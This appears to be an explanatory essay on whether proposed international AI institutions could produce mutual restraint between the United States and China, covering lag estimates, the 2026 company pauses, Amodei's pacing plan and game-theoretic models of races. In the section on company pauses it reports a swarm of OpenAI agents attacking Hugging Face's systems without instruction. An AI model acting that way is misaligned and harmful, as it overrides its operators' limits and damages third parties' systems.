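# Mutual Restraint Between the United States and China in Proposed International AI Institutions

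## The four institutions proposed in 2023

By mid-2023, policymakers, technologists and scholars had begun to call for international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI), often modeled on the bodies that oversee aviation, nuclear energy or climate science. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the tasks that such institutions might perform and describes four designs: a scientific commission, an organization that sets standards, a collaborative that spreads access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. The United States and China lead the field, and each has reason to worry that the other will pull ahead. If all four institutions existed, what would stop the two countries from racing?

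Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the frontier systems of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Developers need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run these systems. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is about 24 times larger, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese system released in November 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

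Racing means advancing AI faster, or with less care, than a state otherwise would, because a rival might get ahead. A country that would build just as fast without a competitor is not racing. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts." Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, favors a slower pace, but in his view, which Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

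Estimates of the American lead vary with how it is measured. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese systems take to match American ones. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese system DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American systems. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

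Some analysts see the two countries as nearly level. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American system 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The Bloomberg figure compares scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and converting that 2.3-point gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the benchmark rise. Rankings also shift with each release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

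The difference can be much wider on particular tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5.

A lag in months is the more useful measure for the study of racing, because Sacks and Amodei both reason about time. But Epoch AI dates systems by public release, and American companies often keep their best systems in-house for months beforehand, so the measure understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to correct for this. The article also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have roughly 16 times the compute of their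 Chinese counterparts, and it argues that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American work. If that is right, Chinese developers stay close in good part because they can learn from American ones.

### Four designs and their precedents

Five of the 2023 paper's eleven authors had ties to companies whose products the proposed bodies would study or regulate, though the paper is frank about how each design might fail. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an independent contractor for OpenAI. The others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Robert Trager at Oxford, held posts at universities and research institutes.

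In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Ho (2023) starts with the benefits and risks that need international management, works out which functions they call for, and only then considers which organizations could perform them. Ho cautions that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, so the older bodies in those fields offer little more than a starting point. The paper's four "models" are idealized types. Existing organizations could take on these roles, and one organization could combine several of them.

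The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how governments might manage them. The obvious precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments and aim to inform policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison has limits. One recent IPCC assessment had 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on some 14,000 papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse and experts disagreed on whether the technology could cause human extinction. Governments that nominate the experts might also influence the findings to suit their own interests.

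An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states to adopt them, and possibly monitor compliance. The paper draws on three precedents for it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for air travel, and states keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issues standards against money laundering, which many states outside its membership adopt because they see an advantage in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and some observers have suggested partly similar inspections for large data centers. Ho and colleagues expected the organization to struggle to keep pace with the technology, since international standard setting tends to be slow, and to persuade states to take part.

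The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI systems and distributes them to societies that private developers serve badly. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does something similar when it negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. The paper also sketches a more speculative role, in which states that accept stricter rules would be rewarded with access to the Collaborative's technology. The closer precedents for that role are the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel and the Atomic Development Authority, a body that diplomats proposed after the Second World War to hold dangerous nuclear technology. If the Collaborative shared powerful general-purpose systems widely, it would risk making misuse easier as well as spreading the benefits.

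The last of the four, the AI Safety Project, would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the fusion experiment ITER. It would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to the best AI systems so they could work together to make such systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Developers might refuse to give this access, because a researcher who can examine a system closely may be able to copy it. The project could also draw safety specialists away from the companies where they are most needed. Ho and colleagues expected "risk-conscious actors like the US and UK governments" to lead the effort, with broader membership later. They do not discuss a role for China, which appears only once in the paper outside the references, as the target of export controls on chips.

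### Eight functions, four objectives

The core of the paper is a table that rates whether each of eight functions serves each of four objectives, using "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The version below swaps the table's rows and columns.

| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonizing regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
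| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Ho and colleagues assign safety research to the Safety Project, consensus building to the Commission, and the development and distribution of frontier AI to the Collaborative. They group the remaining functions as "International Rulemaking and Enforcement" and place the Governance Organization (called an "Agency" in the table) beneath them. Monitoring compliance means using audits, evaluations, certificates and licenses to check for departures from international standards and agreements. Controlling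 inputs means managing or monitoring the ingredients of dangerous systems, such as compute, data and trained models.

"Managing Geopolitical Risk Factors" is the objective most closely related to racing. It addresses the worry that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states unwilling to regulate the technology adequately, and that arguments about national competitiveness will grow stronger as AI improves. The paper's entry for this objective is "Yes" for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. It is "Maybe" for developing and distributing frontier AI, because a share in a common system might induce states to join a governance regime. It is "No" for safety research, consensus building, setting norms and supporting their implementation.

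Those last four functions make up much of the ordinary work of the Safety Project, the Commission and the Governance Organization. Monitoring and input control get an unqualified "Yes" for no other objective. The work that Ho and colleagues judge most relevant to rivalry between states is therefore the work they describe most tentatively. The Governance Organization would only "possibly" monitor compliance with a regime that did not yet exist. A "No" in the table is their judgment of how well a function fits an objective, and they offer no evidence that shared science or common standards have no effect on rivalry.

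The "Yes" for controlling inputs can refer to controls that restrict one side for the benefit of the other. The table's existing example is semiconductor export controls, through which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withhold certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. These controls may widen a lead and make development easier to track, but they do not commit the United States to any limits of its own. The two sides could use input controls reciprocally by each accepting a cap on its compute, but they would first have to negotiate the cap.

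The table has no column for agreeing limits on the leaders' own advance. Monitoring requires an agreement to monitor, and Ho and colleagues identify where one might be needed but do not give any of their four bodies the task of bringing it about. They write that the world "may eventually need international agreements" on geopolitical risks, with institutions to monitor compliance where feasible. They treat high-stakes agreements on AI development by states, comparable to arms control treaties, as a more distant case. Their definition of setting norms and standards covers how AI "can be developed, deployed and regulated", which could in principle include a ceiling on capability, but the "No" for that function under geopolitical risk suggests that they had safety practice in mind.

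It would be unfair to treat the absent column as an error, because the paper's subject is broader than restraint between the two leading powers. The paper is meant to map what international bodies might do for AI in general, including for poorer countries and for trade between differing legal systems. Its taxonomy is described as "non-exhaustive" in the introduction, and the conclusion repeats this caveat and adds that the paper does not claim to have found the most promising grouping of functions.

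### The claim and its premises

A reader who comes to the table with the United States and China in mind may conclude that all four institutions could operate as designed and leave racing between the two untouched. The claim depends on three premises:

1. Both states would gain from mutual restraint, an arrangement in which each limits its own AI advance on condition that the other does too.
2. Such restraint needs certain functions, including agreeing the limits and checking that both sides keep to them.
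3. The four models lack those functions.

If the premise about gains is false and either government prefers an open race, the four institutions may well fail to stop it, but so would any other institution that depended on that government's consent. The premise about functions would be false if each side could watch the other and slow down in step without an organization between them. Whether the four models lack the necessary functions is partly a matter of degree, because the Governance Organization might monitor compliance, which any negotiated limit would require.

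Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that the four institutions would not by themselves produce mutual restraint, not that they would leave racing untouched. Racing includes taking less care because of a rival, and a state might take more care, without limiting its advance, if it learned something new about the dangers or came to fear second place less. The Commission, the Safety Project and the Collaborative could conceivably bring about such changes.

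## What counts as mutual restraint

The three premises all turn on mutual restraint, which is easy to confuse with arrangements that make AI safer or that slow down only one of the two countries. An arrangement counts as mutual restraint if it meets four conditions:

1. It limits a state's own AI advance, either how capable its systems may become or how fast they improve.
2. It binds the leading states, which for now means the United States and China.
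3. Each side's limit depends on the other's, so that a state whose rival breaks the limit is free to drop its own.
4. Each side can tell whether the other is complying.

Companies build most frontier AI, so a government that promised restraint would have to restrict firms on its own territory. The US government has already delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Those measures restricted access to finished systems. A limit on AI progress itself would also have to cover training and research.

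Checking compliance matters because either side may see an advantage in cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A state's willingness to limit an activity may depend on whether it can verify that others are limiting it too. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out.

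Restraint can meet this definition and still be unwise. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious work on what it calls "capability restraint", but cautions that the downsides of the available options can outweigh their benefits even while some danger from AI remains.

### Slowdowns, ceilings, pauses and bans

A reciprocal slowdown limits the rate of advance. If both countries had allowed the compute in their largest training run to double no more than once a year, it could have grown at most about fivefold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, instead of the estimated 24-fold. Both sides would still have improved their systems, but more slowly.

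A capability ceiling limits how capable AI systems may become, however slowly developers get there. Scher and Thiergart examine a cap on the compute used in any training run. They would prefer to allow dangerous development only after an international body had approved the argument for its safety, but they consider the science too immature for that and use compute as a stand-in. Compute is an imperfect measure because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Some proposed ceilings don't specify a number. For example, the Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

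A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would then stop related work too, and all would resume once they had adequate precautions in place. The scheme is for companies, but the United States and China could agree on the same kind of trigger.

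Whether a ban on one dangerous activity counts as mutual restraint depends on the activity. If the United States and China both promised not to use AI to make biological weapons, they would be safer, but each could go on building more capable systems as fast as before. A ban on letting AI systems develop their successors without human involvement would limit progress in AI capabilities, because AI companies increasingly rely on AI to speed up their research.

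### Arrangements that resemble restraint

Common safety standards are the hardest to tell apart from mutual restraint. Both countries could require developers to test every system and protect it from theft, and the developers could then compete to pass the tests first. A standard restrains developers only if meeting it slows them down enough to hold them back, and the delay shrinks as they get better at meeting it. A rule can be both a standard and a ceiling if it bans training beyond a certain level until researchers can show that the resulting system would be controllable.

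Non-proliferation keeps a technology away from third parties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs and went on building more. The two leading AI states could likewise work together to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and smaller powers while racing each other.

Export controls are a form of one-sided denial. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic credits these controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead in compute, and urges the democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If denial worked well enough, the United States might not need an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that strict chip controls and very strong security around trained models could preserve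 the American lead, allowing the US government to regulate frontier AI at home without fearing its development elsewhere, at least in the short term. China would have made no commitment, and its developers would still advance as fast as they could with the chips they had.

Denial can also help bring about a deal. Scher and Thiergart observe that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries means fewer governments have to take part in verification. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual agreement. He also expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. A pact that froze today's gap could therefore meet all four conditions, which do not require equal limits, and still be unacceptable to China.

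Promises about military use do not restrict the development of more capable AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that several nations have given assurances about human control over nuclear weapons, though they doubt that every nuclear power would honor such a commitment. Even if every power did, a state could keep humans in control of its launch decisions while building ever more capable AI for everything else.

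Deterrence holds a state back by threat. A government might stop short of some capability because it expected its rival to sabotage or bomb its data centers. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about such attacks, because cyberattacks might not do enough damage and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that a state might take the risk if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Even a credible threat would not amount to mutual restraint, because the threatened state would have to hold back whether or not the other side did. Threats can, however, help enforce a limit both sides have accepted.

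### Company pauses and proposals in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the training it was doing for deployment. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Neither pause bound the company's competitors, including those in China. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

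More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had just made a similar point in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote, as quoted in Fortune, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Their reason was that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, but did not say who would have to slow down or by how much.

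In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace now. Two developments had convinced him: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm might do. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in strict order:

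- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
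- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

| Event or proposal | Limits own advance | Binds both states | Each limit depends on the other | Each side can check the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | In part, for weeks | No | No | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | No, though it seeks an international effort | Left open | Asks for the tools |
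| Embedded evaluators | No | No | No | Only inside companies that take part |
| Democratic coordination | Yes | No | Among the companies that take part | Partly, through the evaluators |
| Global coordination | Depends on what the states agree | Yes, if China joins | Possibly | Unsolved |

Embedded evaluators would supply evidence that any limit needs, but someone has to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a pact with China, Beijing would also have little reason to rely on evaluators invited in by an American company.

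OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a system may protect its potential users, but it would do little to reassure a rival government, which has to worry about what the company uses internally.

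Democratic coordination deliberately excludes China. The participating companies would give up part of the American lead, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that Amodei would protect the rest with chip controls and measures against model theft. He kept to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he called for legislation including speed limits on AI self-improvement, and for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

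Only some versions of global coordination could meet all four conditions. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. This objection is strongest against remote checks. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors into data centers to compare records of chip use with the work actually done, although they concede that most of the methods they discuss need years of further research.

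### Restraint without an agreement

One state might also slow down first and hope that the other follows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. China might also answer such a pause with one of its own, without either state signing an agreement.

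In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely or less destructive or to lower the cost of preparing for it. They included informal understandings and reciprocated self-restraint as well as treaties. By that standard, tacit restraint counts, provided that each side holds back because the other does and would resume if the other did. Two countries that slowed down because of a chip shortage would not be restraining each other, although they would look much the same from outside. The difference is in what each would do if its rival sped up, which the governments themselves might not know in advance.

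Nuclear testing offers a precedent for restraint without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. They had a common idea of what a test was, but two states slowing down AI in parallel would have no agreed line between ordinary progress and a breach. One might mistake a delayed product for restraint or a routine release for a provocation, and it would have no set procedure for asking. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about its effects. Public releases are easiest for a rival to watch, but a country can stop releasing systems and keep improving them.

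Tacit restraint therefore weakens the premise that restraint needs certain functions, but does not overturn it. Two governments could work out a rough limit by watching and responding to each other's actions, without an organization between them. They would still have to understand the limit in the same way and find some way to check it, and the less visible the activity, the harder both would be without talking.

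## Why rivals may race when both would gain from slowing down

Two governments might fail to slow down together even if each could monitor the other and both would gain. Much depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. If the United States and China each choose between restraint and advance, each state faces four possible outcomes: both show restraint (worth C to that state), it advances alone (T), both race (R), or it alone shows restraint (S).

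An analyst who overlooks one of the four possible outcomes can reach the wrong answer. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author compared a British railway alone, a Russian railway alone and both together. He favored building because a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off, but he never mentioned that neither side might build. People who want faster AI development because China will otherwise get there first also overlook the case where both sides hold back, unless they explain why joint restraint is out of reach.

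### Four games

| Game | One state's ranking, best outcome first | What an institution must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Advance alone; both restrain; both race; restrain alone | Enforcement |
| Assurance game | Both restrain; advance alone; both race; restrain alone | Reassurance |
| Deadlock | Advance alone; both race; both restrain; restrain alone | Nothing that would work |
| Pure coordination | Both restrain or both race (equally good); advance alone or restrain alone (equally bad) | A common standard |

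In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by advancing, whether or not the other does. If China holds back, the United States gains more by advancing (T) than by also holding back (C). If China advances, the United States still does better by advancing (R) than by holding back alone (S). China faces the same choice, so both race, although both prefer joint restraint. A promise alone does not change this, because each would still gain by breaking it. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, argues that states can escape this kind of dilemma only through what he calls collaboration, a formal arrangement for monitoring cheating and securing compliance.

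In an assurance game, each state prefers joint restraint to any other outcome and advances only if it doubts that the other will hold back. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who prefers stag may still chase the rabbit because he suspects another hunter is about to, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to run.

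The more a state would lose by restraining itself alone, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will also hold back. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a state, advancing alone 3, a race 2 and restraining alone 1. The state should then restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If restraining alone is instead worth −7, because its rival would then dominate it, the state needs to be at least 90% sure. An institution can help by providing evidence that the other side is holding back. Stein suggests that extradition treaties provide this kind of assurance.

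Deadlock occurs when at least one government prefers an open race to joint restraint. An institution that needs that government's consent cannot help until the government changes its mind, perhaps because it learns something new about the dangers or because the other side offers it something in return.

In a pure coordination problem, the two sides care only about making the same choice. This doesn't plausibly describe racing, because each state also cares who is ahead, but coordination problems come up inside any agreement. If the United States and China had already agreed to cap training compute, they would need a common way of counting it, and once they had one, neither would gain by counting differently. According to Stein, such conventions enforce themselves because anyone who departs from them suffers for it immediately. A driver who ignores a red light, for example, risks a crash right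 away, even if no other driver retaliates.

Martin (1992), in *Interests, Power, and Multilateralism*, expects multilateral organizations to be a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. If she is right, a body with broad membership, such as the aviation organization ICAO, is a better model for common technical standards than for a limit that two rivals are each tempted to break.

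The two governments may also have different incentives. One might be tempted to cheat whatever its rival did, while the other would cooperate if it were sure its rival would too. Stein expects an agreement between them to have unequal provisions, some to keep the first from cheating and others to reassure the second.

### Disagreement about the rankings

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would gain from slowing down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do.) They argue that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers of haste, may overestimate the benefits of winning, and overlook the chance that racing will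 provoke the other state to race too. If these problems are serious enough, racing is no longer always the better choice.

Jervis points out that if both sides consider mutual defection the worst outcome, the game becomes Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to press on should give way. A government that thought a race would probably end with humans losing control of AI would prefer to stop even if its rival did not. But each side would then have a reason to persuade the other that it will never stop. Governments also may not rank the outcomes this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

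Fear can also produce a race between states that only want to be safe. Jervis describes the security dilemma, in which many of the measures a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could threaten any country with a coast. Similarly, an AI system that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can find them in a rival's, and the rival has only that country's assurances about how it will use the system.

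In Jervis's account, the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives this dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and need not advance as a precaution. When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. Policymakers who disagree about whether the United States could live with a Chinese lead in AI will also disagree about how much evidence they need before agreeing to a limit.

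### When repeated play can sustain restraint

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asks why states cooperate in some cases and not in others when no world government enforces their agreements. One reason they cooperate is that they deal with each other repeatedly. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the game is repeated, the other side can respond to a breach by racing, so a state considering cheating has to weigh one period of advantage against a long race.

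Suppose that each state restrains itself until the other advances and then races forever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A state that keeps to the limit gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − w) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + wR/(1 − w). Keeping to the limit is at least as good as cheating if

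C/(1 − w) ≥ T + wR/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2, w must be at least one half. A cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later period. When w is exactly one half, the later losses are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1 and cancels the gain. If the gain from cheating is larger, say T = 10, w must be at least 7/8.

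Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If a breach goes unnoticed for two periods, the cheater collects T twice, so w² must reach the threshold instead of w. In the example with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The calculation also assumes that the victim can still retaliate afterwards. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit, made to gain a lead before the other side can answer. Let p be the probability that a breakout yields a decisive lead, and suppose that the winner would then enjoy T in every later period because its rival could no longer do anything about it. The condition becomes

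w(1 − p) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the original payoffs and a 20% chance that cheating brings a decisive lead, restraint holds only if w, the weight a government gives the future, is at least 0.625. If the chance is 50% or more, no weight below 1 is enough. If cheating is certain to bring a decisive lead, it beats restraint however much a government cares about the future, since the government gets T forever instead of C. Patience can even strengthen the temptation to cheat, because a patient government also places more value on a permanent win.

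Stein doubted that repetition would often be enough to sustain cooperation between states, even without AI. States can disappear, so they cannot assume that the game will go on indefinitely, and the stakes are usually high enough that fear of exploitation leads them to defect unless they have a formal agreement. If two states both expect the contest to end at a known point, for example when one of them builds superintelligence, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last period. Neither can therefore trust the other in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present.

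These objections are strongest against limits that allow a large gain from a single breach. Jervis, drawing on Thomas Schelling, recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. In an AI agreement, the two sides could set a limit low enough that a cheater would have to pass several visible stages before its lead became dangerous. The threat to race deters a cheater only if it expects to be caught early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

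### Deep agreements and hard bargaining

States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters less than it seems and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The three measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise do. A state can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement while the others comply, so deeper agreements need a stronger threat of punishment.

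A cap on training compute set above what either country planned to use would be a shallow agreement. Both sides would probably obey it, but their compliance would be weak evidence that they would obey a cap that made them cancel training runs. The Chayeses' point about ambiguity applies to both caps, since unclear rules could still cause trouble if the two sides honestly disagree about what counts as training, as they may.

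An agreement can be harder to reach when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, even if that expectation makes the agreement easier to enforce. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon modeled states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then decide whether to keep it. When they expect a deal to last, each has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with the result for longer. Both may then delay, with great harm to themselves, although each would prefer either side's terms to no deal.

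One of the terms the United States and China would have to settle is how much of the American lead a deal would preserve. Salib's expectation that China would refuse permanent second place is an example of what Fearon described. If China could reopen the terms after two years, it would lose less by accepting an unfavorable first deal. But if either side expected the deal to collapse after two years, it would have less to lose by cheating before then.

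### Formal models of technology races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus care wins, and its level of care is also the probability that its system is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing.

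In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by d and works at care level s. The follower can overtake only by taking less care than s − d, which gives it a payoff of at most about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's care can be no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the leader can raise its care to 0.4.

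Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, teams may also take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival that slows down. The model therefore leaves out the mechanism that sustains restraint in repeated play.

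*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g that is below the maximum. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself to stay at the threshold.

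The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more from a race than from pacing, and no equilibrium keeps them at the threshold. This is close to deadlock.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both prefer pacing, but either pacing or racing can sustain itself, as in an assurance game.
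- Above (1 − g)α, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

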